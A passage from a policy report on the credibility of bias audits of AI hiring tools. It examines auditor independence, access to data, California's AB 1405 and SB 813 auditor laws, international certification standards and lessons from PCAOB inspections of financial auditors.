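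Through interviews and documents, ORCAA still found that HireVue had been sending about 5 percent of videos to human reviewers because the videos contained too little to score, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Much of the difference came from very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA did not report whether these candidates did better or worse than they would have with a human reviewer.

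A second outside review of HireVue also relied on documents and staff. HireVue says the reviewer, Dr. Landers, spent 18 hours in meetings and read nearly 1,000 pages. These sources are better evidence of HireVue's methods than of how its tests treated candidates.

### What the Northeastern team could test

The Northeastern team received eight "notebooks", the files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One was blank, six came from recent client projects, and one came with the complete data for its project. The team did not tell pymetrics which tests it planned. The team tried to make the software release a biased model by entering manipulated data about a client's employees, and failed every time. It also found that nothing in the notebook prevented a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and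 a second reviewer to prevent this.

The audit team declared that pymetrics had passed, but the agreed scope excluded combinations of race and sex, the yearly tests on real applicants, and whether the games predict job performance. Wilson, who led the audit, stressed to HR Brew (2022) that he had not tested the tool's validity.

This scope helps explain why pymetrics passed the audit even though Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions it had screened. The Northeastern team checked that pymetrics tested each model on a balanced group of past players before release, whereas Bommasani and colleagues studied actual applicants. A model can treat the test group evenly but applicants unevenly, especially if a job attracts an unusual mix of people. The two studies also used different cut-offs. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond when Fortune (2026)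 asked about the later findings.

### Payment and publicity

The Northeastern team thought that free audits would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid, so it accepted money, but as a grant to the university. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the team's final report, describes all payments as made up front. The university's contract with pymetrics makes the last third due within 30 days of a "Completion Date", so the timing is a little less clear. The team's later paper explains that all the money arrived before pymetrics saw the findings, which is the more important safeguard.

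Wilson's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section redacted at pymetrics' request. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but the auditors kept the final say over their text. Less reassuringly, four pymetrics employees co-authored the academic paper, although they did not write or change the audit's methods or results. Wilson also signed an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors, which protected the company's secrets but did not stop him from joining pymetrics.

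HireVue had more control over how the public learned of its audit. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion, and in *Industry leadership* it called the audited test "representative". But ORCAA had written that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue defended its description to The Markup (2021), saying the chosen use overlapped substantially with the tests most of its candidates take. It may have meant that the test was typical even if the client's use of it was not, but a reader of the press release could not have known about that difference.

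Brookings observes that academics with other income produced a more thorough audit than a firm that depended on auditing work. Two cases are too few to show that money made the difference, and the audits also had different aims. ORCAA set out to help HireVue find and discuss concerns, while the Northeastern team tested a specific claim.

### Is the audited tool the one in use?

A system or dataset prepared for an audit may differ from the one in use. The difference may be deliberate or accidental. For example, a vendor might hand over last month's version by mistake, or an employer's export might drop applicants who withdrew. Query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the live system and nothing treats the test applications differently from real ones, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in claiming that a match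 is guaranteed.

The Northeastern team assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith. Pymetrics picked the six sample notebooks, five of them at random, and the team then watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched the notebooks. Three years later, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) made the audited company responsible for presenting its documents fairly, while the auditor gave an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing. Financial auditors also work from their clients' statements, but they ask banks to confirm the balances.

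Brookings recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith, and that vendors keep the versions of models they have used. Several checks would make this practical:

- **Version records.** The vendor logs every change to the model and its settings, and stores a digital fingerprint of each version. If the fingerprint of the audited copy matches the log, the auditor has the right file.
- **Replaying decisions.** The auditor runs past applications through the audited copy and compares the results with the scores that employers received at the time.
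- **Sampling by the auditor.** The auditor, not the company, chooses which models and applicants to examine. Brookings suggests sampling separately from each type of model or job, so that common ones don't crowd out the rest.
- **Checking for missing people.** The auditor picks applicants from a separate source, such as the confirmation emails the employer sent, and looks for them in the audit file.

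The last check needs only a small sample of applicants. If the file omits 5 percent of applicants at random, an auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen applicants has about a 5 percent chance (0.95^60) of finding no one missing. But the check proves little if the company can edit the emails as well as the file.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to rule out serious deception only at its highest level of assurance, which it describes as not yet feasible for leading AI companies. A vendor with one résumé scorer is much easier to check. The paper also recommends that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Retraining a hiring tool's model or changing its cut-off could therefore end an audit's validity within a year.

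### Access without giving away secrets

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, applicants' personal data or information useful to hackers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mostly justify controlling access rather than refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe three protections. An auditor can run tests remotely without being able to copy the model, work on site in a secure room, or sign a confidentiality agreement with penalties. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor.

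In the pymetrics audit, the team did all its analysis on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, and the data contained no names. Removing names doesn't make records anonymous, because an employer, job title and date may be enough to identify someone. An auditor therefore still needs rules on copying and deleting the data.

Casper and colleagues also discuss giving auditors a mock version of the system and data. The auditors write their tests on the mock version, and the tests are then run on the real one. With hiring records, this would keep real applicants' details from the auditor, but someone would have to check that the company ran the tests unchanged.

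All of these safeguards depend on the company cooperating, which a law can require. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give their auditors the relevant data, admit them to their premises and answer their questions. New York's hiring law places no such duty on vendors. Kalkar and colleagues would let the auditor set out what it needs in a plan before testing begins. A supervisory body would judge whether the requests were proportionate. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

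An auditor's legal right to get data from one party may not be enough if another party holds the data. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to supply it in a credible, complete and timely form. An employer whose vendor stores the hiring records could have the same problem, so a duty to share data with auditors should apply to vendors too.

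### Researchers' access in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers their own route to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A national regulator must first approve the researchers, who have to show that they are independent of commercial interests and that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate to their research. The platform may ask for changes to the request and offer other data that serve the same purpose. The Act also envisages secure "data vaults" for sensitive material.

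So far, the clearest results concern a separate part of the article, which covers data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request such data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. These cases show that regulators will enforce the article, but they provide less evidence about the route to non-public data, which opened only in late October 2025.

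Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would help little with bias audits of hiring tools. Most vendors are far too small to be covered, and researchers can use the data only to study the broad risks that platforms create in the EU. LinkedIn is covered, so a researcher might study whether it shows job advertisements to men and women equally. A commercial auditor could not request data under Article 40, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. The article is more useful as a model, since it shows that a law can give outsiders access to confidential data without letting the company choose who gets it.

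### Testing without permission

Outsiders can also test a system without permission. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) lists methods such as collecting data from websites, gathering reports from users, and creating "sock puppets", fake users that the tester controls. A tester could send matched applications to an employer and see which ones advance. This avoids the risk that the company prepares a special version for the audit, but the tester sees only a few outcomes and takes up recruiters' time.

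Testing with fake accounts also carries legal risk, because it usually breaks a website's terms of service. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models can lose their access or face legal threats. In the United States, Wilson and his Northeastern colleague Mislove, before they audited pymetrics, went to court over their plan to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court held that merely breaking a site's terms would not be a crime under the main computer-hacking law. The ruling did not stop a website from closing their accounts or suing for breach of contract.

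A "safe harbour" would protect testers who follow agreed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a targeted safe harbour for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice. For hiring tools, the rules might limit the number of fake applications, forbid the collection of real applicants' data, and give the company time to fix a security flaw before publication. They should not let the company delay publication of a bias finding indefinitely.

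### What the auditor may publish

An auditor's access is of limited value to the public if the company controls what is published. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the supervisory body, and giving the public a standard statement of what the auditor tested, the result and its limits. This protects trade secrets without letting the company publish only the flattering parts. Published results must also leave out some details to protect applicants' privacy. If a table shows that two Pacific Islander women applied for a job and neither advanced, people who know them may be able to identify them.

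Auditors also need the right to correct a client's description of their work. A cover page accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Harver mentions compliance with the audit requirements and then refers to "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". New York's law does not require a finding of fairness, so complying with it does not show that the tools are fair. A contract could let the auditor approve such statements in advance, or publish a correction if the client ignores its objections.

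### When the evidence is insufficient

Sometimes the correct finding is that the evidence does not support a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company cannot improve its audit result by withholding information. The Digital Services Act similarly requires auditors to explain why they could not examine something or reach an opinion.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares an audit to a statistical test, in which one side has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, missing data help the company. In the earlier example with ten men and ten women, an impact ratio of 0.6 could easily be due to chance, so the tool would pass. If the auditor instead presumed that the tool was unfair, it would fail. Readers would not learn from either verdict that the auditor had too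 few applicants to judge.

An auditor could decide in advance what counts as insufficient evidence. For example, it could give no verdict when the plausible range for an impact ratio, after allowing for chance and missing data, extends above and below 0.8. The auditor would still publish the range and list the records that would narrow it.

An inconclusive finding also needs consequences, because if it satisfied the law, a vendor that expected a ratio of 0.6 would have good reason to supply poor data. A regulator could allow one inconclusive audit for a new tool or a small employer, and set a deadline for collecting better evidence. If the company had the evidence and refused to share it, the regulator could treat the audit as not done, and the employer would have to stop using the tool.

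## Would registering or accrediting auditors make audits more credible?

Rules on payment, side business and access achieve little unless someone checks that auditors follow them. New York keeps no list of bias auditors and requires no qualifications of them. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, and an international standard now sets rules for firms that certify how companies manage AI. Most such schemes assess the auditor, and few check whether finished audits are correct.

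### What each kind of check can detect

Registration puts an auditor's name and details on an official list. Personal certification shows that an individual has passed an exam or has enough experience. In accreditation, a higher body examines a firm's procedures, staff and sources of income, and usually watches some of its audits. In an inspection, an outsider selects finished audits and checks the work behind them.

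| Check | A problem it can catch | A problem it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm that keeps selling audits after the state has struck it off | An audit based on random numbers |
| Personal certification | An auditor who never learned the method | A skilled auditor who favours a client |
| Accreditation of the firm | A consulting arm that advises the firm's audit clients | A careless audit that nobody watched |
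| Inspection of finished audits | An audit based on random numbers | A bad audit that the inspector did not select |

Registration or accreditation helps identify careful auditors only if careless ones have more trouble getting it. Suppose 60 of 100 auditors are careful and 40 are careless. If a registry admits all of them, 60 percent of registered auditors are careful, the same share as before. If an accreditation body passes 90 percent of the careful auditors but only 30 percent of the careless ones, it accredits 54 careful auditors and 12 careless ones, so 82 percent of accredited auditors are careful.

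Inspection is much better at catching auditors who are often careless than those who are occasionally careless. Suppose a firm completes 40 audits a year and an inspector picks five at random. If 20 of the 40 are bad, the inspector has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only four are bad, the chance is 43 percent.

A registry can still make inspection more effective, because inspectors need to know which auditors exist and have a penalty to threaten them with. If DCWP found a worthless bias audit today, it could pursue the employer but could not stop the auditor from selling another. However, licensing did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest without regular rechecks of their work.

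### California's registry of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must submit its business details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures, from which it may remove trade secrets. Auditors must also pay a yearly fee.

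The law requires no exam, minimum experience or accreditation to join the registry. Auditors must assign people who together have the skills for the job, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering a firm. The agency may adopt further professional standards, so the entry requirements could become stricter. The registry must state that registration is not a state endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, where customers could easily mistake the numbers for a mark of quality.

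Other parts of the law would help anyone who later checked an audit. The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. But the report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or file it with the state.

The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the law does not require routine inspections. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to complain about a report she can't see. The auditor's employees are in a better position to complain, and the law forbids auditors from silencing them or retaliating. New York also relies on complaints and reportedly received two in two years, so there is little reason to expect many.

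If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Losing the right to sell covered audits is a more serious threat than anything auditors face under New York's law. But these provisions apply only to registered auditors, and AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for a firm that never registers. California's general law against unlawful business practices may apply to such firms.

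The registry could also be expensive for small firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. The law lets the agency charge less than its full costs, but the state would then have to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

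### Would the registry cover a hiring-bias audit?

AB 1405 prohibits unregistered firms from conducting an AI audit only if the audit's purpose is to assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition, a group that supported both laws, leaves out this limit when it describes the ban in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

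Under this definition, hiring audits that look similar can be treated differently. If the retailer pays a firm to calculate impact ratios for its New York web page, the audit is probably not covered, because it measures outcomes and is done to comply with another jurisdiction's law. If the retailer asks a firm whether its controls on the résumé scorer are good enough to comply with California's ban on employment discrimination, the audit probably is covered, even though it is voluntary.

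The hardest case is a voluntary audit that calculates impact ratios for Californian applicants. Its purpose may be to avoid breaking state law, but the auditor could argue that the audit tested the tool's results and not the retailer's controls. California's employment rules treat anti-bias testing as relevant evidence in a discrimination case but do not require it, so the test is also hard to call "necessary" for compliance. An auditor who wanted to avoid registering could describe the work as statistical testing, unless the agency's regulations closed this gap.

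The definition was even narrower in an earlier draft, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) collected in March 2026. That draft covered only audits that a state statute required a third party to carry out. As of July 2026, California had enacted no such requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The draft would therefore have covered no existing audits. The final law covers some voluntary audits, but it is unclear whether it covers the most common kind of bias audit.

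### How the rules on independence changed

Legislators rewrote much of AB 1405 before passing it. Some rules on auditors' conflicts of interest became weaker and others became stricter:

| | March 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the client | Not within 12 months after the audit | Not while working on the audit |
| Having worked for the client | No audit if the client employed the auditor in the past 12 months | The firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a client job with material responsibility for what it is auditing |
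| Financial ties | None except the audit fee | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Not allowed |
| Advice in the report | Steps to comply with state law and meet industry standards | Measures that would fix each deficiency, "if appropriate" |

The biggest loss in the final law is the 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with the client after the audit. The law forbids individual auditors from seeking or negotiating for such a job during the audit, but they can start looking the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to work for the client therefore still has a reason to please it.

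The rule on financial ties now depends on judgement. If a firm charges the retailer $30,000 for an audit and $300,000 to train its managers, the draft would probably have barred the firm from doing the audit, because the training contract gave it a financial interest besides the audit fee. Under the final law, the firm can argue that training managers does not impair its judgement of the software. The firm decides this first, and the agency may never review its decision. The final law also says that reasonable payment for the audit is not by itself a conflict.

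The final law is clearly better than the draft on self-review. It bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. A firm that retrained the résumé scorer could not audit the result, and this ban, unlike a waiting period, does not expire.

The final law also requires less advice from auditors. The draft required every report to explain how the company could comply with state law, which came close to making legal advice part of the audit. The final law still requires reports to include measures that would fix each deficiency, but only "if appropriate", so an auditor can leave them out. An auditor who describes a fix has probably not materially designed it, so the self-review ban would not necessarily stop that auditor from judging the fix the next year.

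The final text also drops the draft's explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. Auditors must still use objective judgement and sign a statement that they followed the law, so a deliberate lie would probably break other rules.

### The exemption for accountants

The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping oversight. The final law still requires accountants to register, but it treats them as meeting its standards for reports and independence if they follow their profession's own rules and their report covers the required subjects.

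This avoids making accountants follow two sets of conflict rules, and their own rules are more detailed than those in AB 1405. But an accountant can meet general accounting rules without being able to spot a misleading impact ratio. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The troubles of the SOC 2 market suggest some caution, because licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports too.

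### State-approved verifiers under SB 813

The other law, SB 813, is more selective. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has expert staff and manages conflicts of interest. It must also create procedures for suspending IVOs, for example over false statements in an audit or lapses in cybersecurity.

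An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company still chooses its IVO and can hire a more lenient one the next year. An IVO must also be independent of the assessed company's management and control, but the law does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, which could at least reveal heavy dependence on a few companies.

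Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". SB 813 states that companies need not hire an IVO, and a press release from its author's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. An employer could hire an IVO to look for hiring bias, but it could also hire someone else or nobody. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing auditors, but neither measure targets hiring software.

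### From a liability shield to a piece of evidence

The most important changes to SB 813 concerned what a company would gain from an audit. The bill once let the Attorney General designate private certifiers, according to the summaries of earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a system they had certified injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*.

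That version would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. If a rejected applicant sued the retailer for discrimination, the retailer could point to such an audit, and the applicant could reply that the audit pooled the data or that the retailer ignored its findings. A weak audit could still help the retailer if the court didn't understand its flaws.

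By summer 2026 the bill also included a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI audits and procedures for suspending auditors. One tier of standards would have covered compliance with state law, and a higher tier best practice. Legislators removed the commission and both tiers on 24 August. The agency must now convene working groups to help identify existing standards, and the groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. Using existing standards is cheaper and avoids duplicating international work, but nobody has a clear duty to write a standard for bias audits if no good one exists.

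### The case for and against the two laws

Supporters argued that California needed qualified auditors before it could sensibly require audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, which thought a registry would help companies find and hire their first auditor. TechEquity Action, another advocacy group, expected common practices to catch problems before they harmed people and led to lawsuits. Some supporters also stood to gain, including the audit firm Eticas, which backed SB 813, and BABL AI, which had praised AB 1405.

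The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, opposed both laws. In August 2026, BSA (2026) complained that they "put the cart before the horse" by regulating auditors before there were mature standards. Its letter on the nearly final bill, BSA's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), adds more specific objections:

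- The state's approval could give weak auditors credibility, because SB 813 doesn't require a minimum record of past work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods.
- California's criteria could drift away from international standards.
- The law does not explain how a standard becomes "identified", even though this affects how courts treat an audit.
- Companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court.

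The first objection is the strongest. SB 813 leaves nearly every hard decision about auditors' competence to the agency, and a badly designed state label could be worse than none because readers would trust it more. The agency can still write strict criteria, so the objection is more a reason to check what it publishes by 2028 than to have no law.

The objection about court pressure is also partly right. Under SB 813, failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but the bill does not stop a plaintiff from mentioning that the employer never had an audit. Some pressure to test hiring tools may be desirable, but the standards should be good enough to make the tests worth buying.

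BSA would rather have companies run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their own systems. These measures can catch problems early, but they cannot replace an independent audit, because the company is judging itself.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission in the earlier draft, arguing that seven people could not have enough expertise for fields as different as health care and transport, and that the bill didn't specify whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process. The final law deals with the first complaint by dropping the commission.

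The Chamber and other industry groups had also opposed AB 1405 in 2025, partly because AI auditors lacked standards, professional rules and accountability. The Assembly committee quotes their letter and suggests that this missing framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. If lawmakers wait for a mature profession before requiring audits, and the profession has too few customers until audits are required, neither the requirements nor the profession will develop quickly. New York ran the opposite risk by creating a market for audits without vetting the auditors.

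### An international standard for certifiers

BSA's preferred route already exists for one kind of AI audit. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to develop or run AI. A company that wants a certificate pays a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems (ISO, 2025).

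A national accreditation body checks the certifier in turn, and accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements. The British body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), reported in September 2025 that it was close to accrediting its first seven certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more had applied. It was also observing certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. One certifier, BSI, now holds accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies (BSI, 2026).

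The conflict rules are stricter than California's. India's accreditation board reproduces many of them in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026):

- A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment".
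- It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.
- It may not market its services as linked with a consultancy's, and must act if a consultancy claims that choosing this certifier will make certification easier, faster or cheaper.
- It must evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

The rule on marketing addresses ties between preparers and auditors like those in the SOC 2 market. The rule on specific solutions is in tension with California's AB 1405, which calls for auditors to describe measures that would fix a deficiency. A firm working under both could rely on the words "if appropriate" in AB 1405 to leave those measures out.

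Even with these safeguards, the client chooses and pays the certifier. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular tool treats groups equally. A vendor could hold one while its résumé scorer had an impact ratio of 0.5 for women, if it had suitable procedures for such risks and the certifier did not examine that tool closely. A good management system should lead the vendor to find the gap, but the certificate does not include the ratio, so it does not give an employer the evidence that a bias audit would.

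The accreditation of testing laboratories is a closer model for bias audits. The standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible, often by testing identical samples. An accreditation body could likewise send every bias auditor the same invented hiring records, with hidden faults such as duplicate applicants, a missing month and a pooled gap, and check which auditors found them. This would test competence much better than reading an auditor's procedures, although auditors who knew it was a test would probably take more care than usual.

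### Britain's slower route and certificates for individuals

The UK government considered three ways to improve AI audits and related services, which it calls "AI assurance". *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists them as certifying or registering individuals, certifying the process an auditor uses, and accrediting audit firms. The government chose to start with individuals. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, by the accountants' institute ICAEW, says the main drawback of accrediting firms now is that the technical standards to accredit them against are few and narrow.

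The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, set out plans for a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and list the information auditors need from companies. Certification or registration could follow later. The government launched the consortium in June 2026, and BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* confirms the same three tasks. techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, reports in *One year on* that work on all three was still under way a year after the roadmap.

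This order makes sense, because an exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. But a voluntary code does little to constrain careless auditors, who can decline to sign it. Britain hopes its AI assurance market will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035. If demand grows that fast before anyone can enforce standards, Britain could repeat New York's mistake on a larger scale.

Individuals can already buy certificates. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced in August that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit AI management systems. This means an outside body has checked how PECB certifies people, which is an advantage over unaccredited certificates. But the certificates cover ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and someone can understand that standard well and still misread an impact ratio for a small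 group. An employer choosing a bias auditor should therefore ask what the auditor's certification exam covered.

### Calls for an audit oversight board

Researchers had asked for stronger supervision before New York began enforcing its law. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Almost none of the survey respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The researchers recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to people when algorithms are used to evaluate them, and publication of key findings. They also recommended that auditors be formally evaluated and "potentially" accredited.

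The survey shows what people in the field wanted, not what makes audits accurate. Some of them also stood to gain, since mandatory audits create work for auditors. The caution about accreditation was sensible, because an expensive licence could exclude journalists, academics and community groups, who have exposed problems that paid auditors might not look for. AB 1405 reduces this risk by defining an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. A journalist investigating for her own newspaper should not need to register, though the ban on unregistered audits could be clearer about this.

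Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that audits are unlikely to make companies accountable unless the surrounding institutions are well designed. One of their proposals was an audit oversight board to vet auditors and supervise their conduct.

Some of these ideas have since become law in part. New York requires audits, notices and a published summary, but lacks clear standards for judging the results. California will have a registry and designated verifiers, but neither law creates a board that must inspect their work. The commission that legislators dropped from SB 813 would have been closer to such a board, although its main job was to write standards and procedures. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, a federal centre would license verifiers, review their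 audits and discipline them. The draft concerns developers of the most advanced AI, so the centre would not supervise an ordinary bias audit of a résumé scorer.

### What inspection has achieved in financial auditing

The usual model for such a board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Accounting firms must register with it before they can audit listed US companies. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers behind selected audits, and the board can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

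The new regime seems to have driven out some bad auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms. On average, they had done worse than those that stayed, both in reviews of their work and in complying with the board's rules. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a warning that the business might fail. But the reforms of 2002 changed many things at once, so inspections may not be the only cause.

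A study of foreign auditors better isolates the effect of inspection. Some governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, although companies from those countries were listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often about failing businesses and were more likely to report serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news.

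Inspection has not made bad audits rare. The board's staff found that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors were licensed and registered and knew they might be inspected, so a registry alone would not guarantee good work.

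A registered auditor can still violate auditing standards on a large scale, as the accounting firm BF Borgers did. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the firm had failed to follow those standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier years and changed the dates. The SEC permanently barred the firm from doing audit work for SEC filings, but investors had already relied on its audits for years.

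Auditors can also prepare for an inspection if they learn which files the inspectors will open. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because senior staff had used confidential lists from the board to learn which audits it planned to inspect, and then revised the working papers for those audits. A regulator of bias auditors should therefore choose files late, keep the choice secret and require auditors to lock their records when they sign the report. AB 1405's ten-year rule preserves documents but does not explicitly stop an auditor from editing them.

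Inspections help customers less when the results stay private. Congress lets the PCAOB keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months, and the public inspection reports don't name the firm's clients. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no sign that companies used the board's reports to tell good audit firms from bad ones. Secrecy may encourage firms to cooperate, but it makes it harder for an auditor to win business by being strict. An inspector of bias audits could publish the auditor's name, the fault and the corrected impact ratios without revealing the vendor's code.

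The inspectors also have to be skilled, as DCWP's weak review of published audits showed. The PCAOB can hire experienced accountants because it has a budget of about $400 million. Inspecting bias audits would cost far less, because there are few of them and the calculations are short. A few statisticians with the power to demand the original hiring records could recheck a large share of New York's published audits every year.
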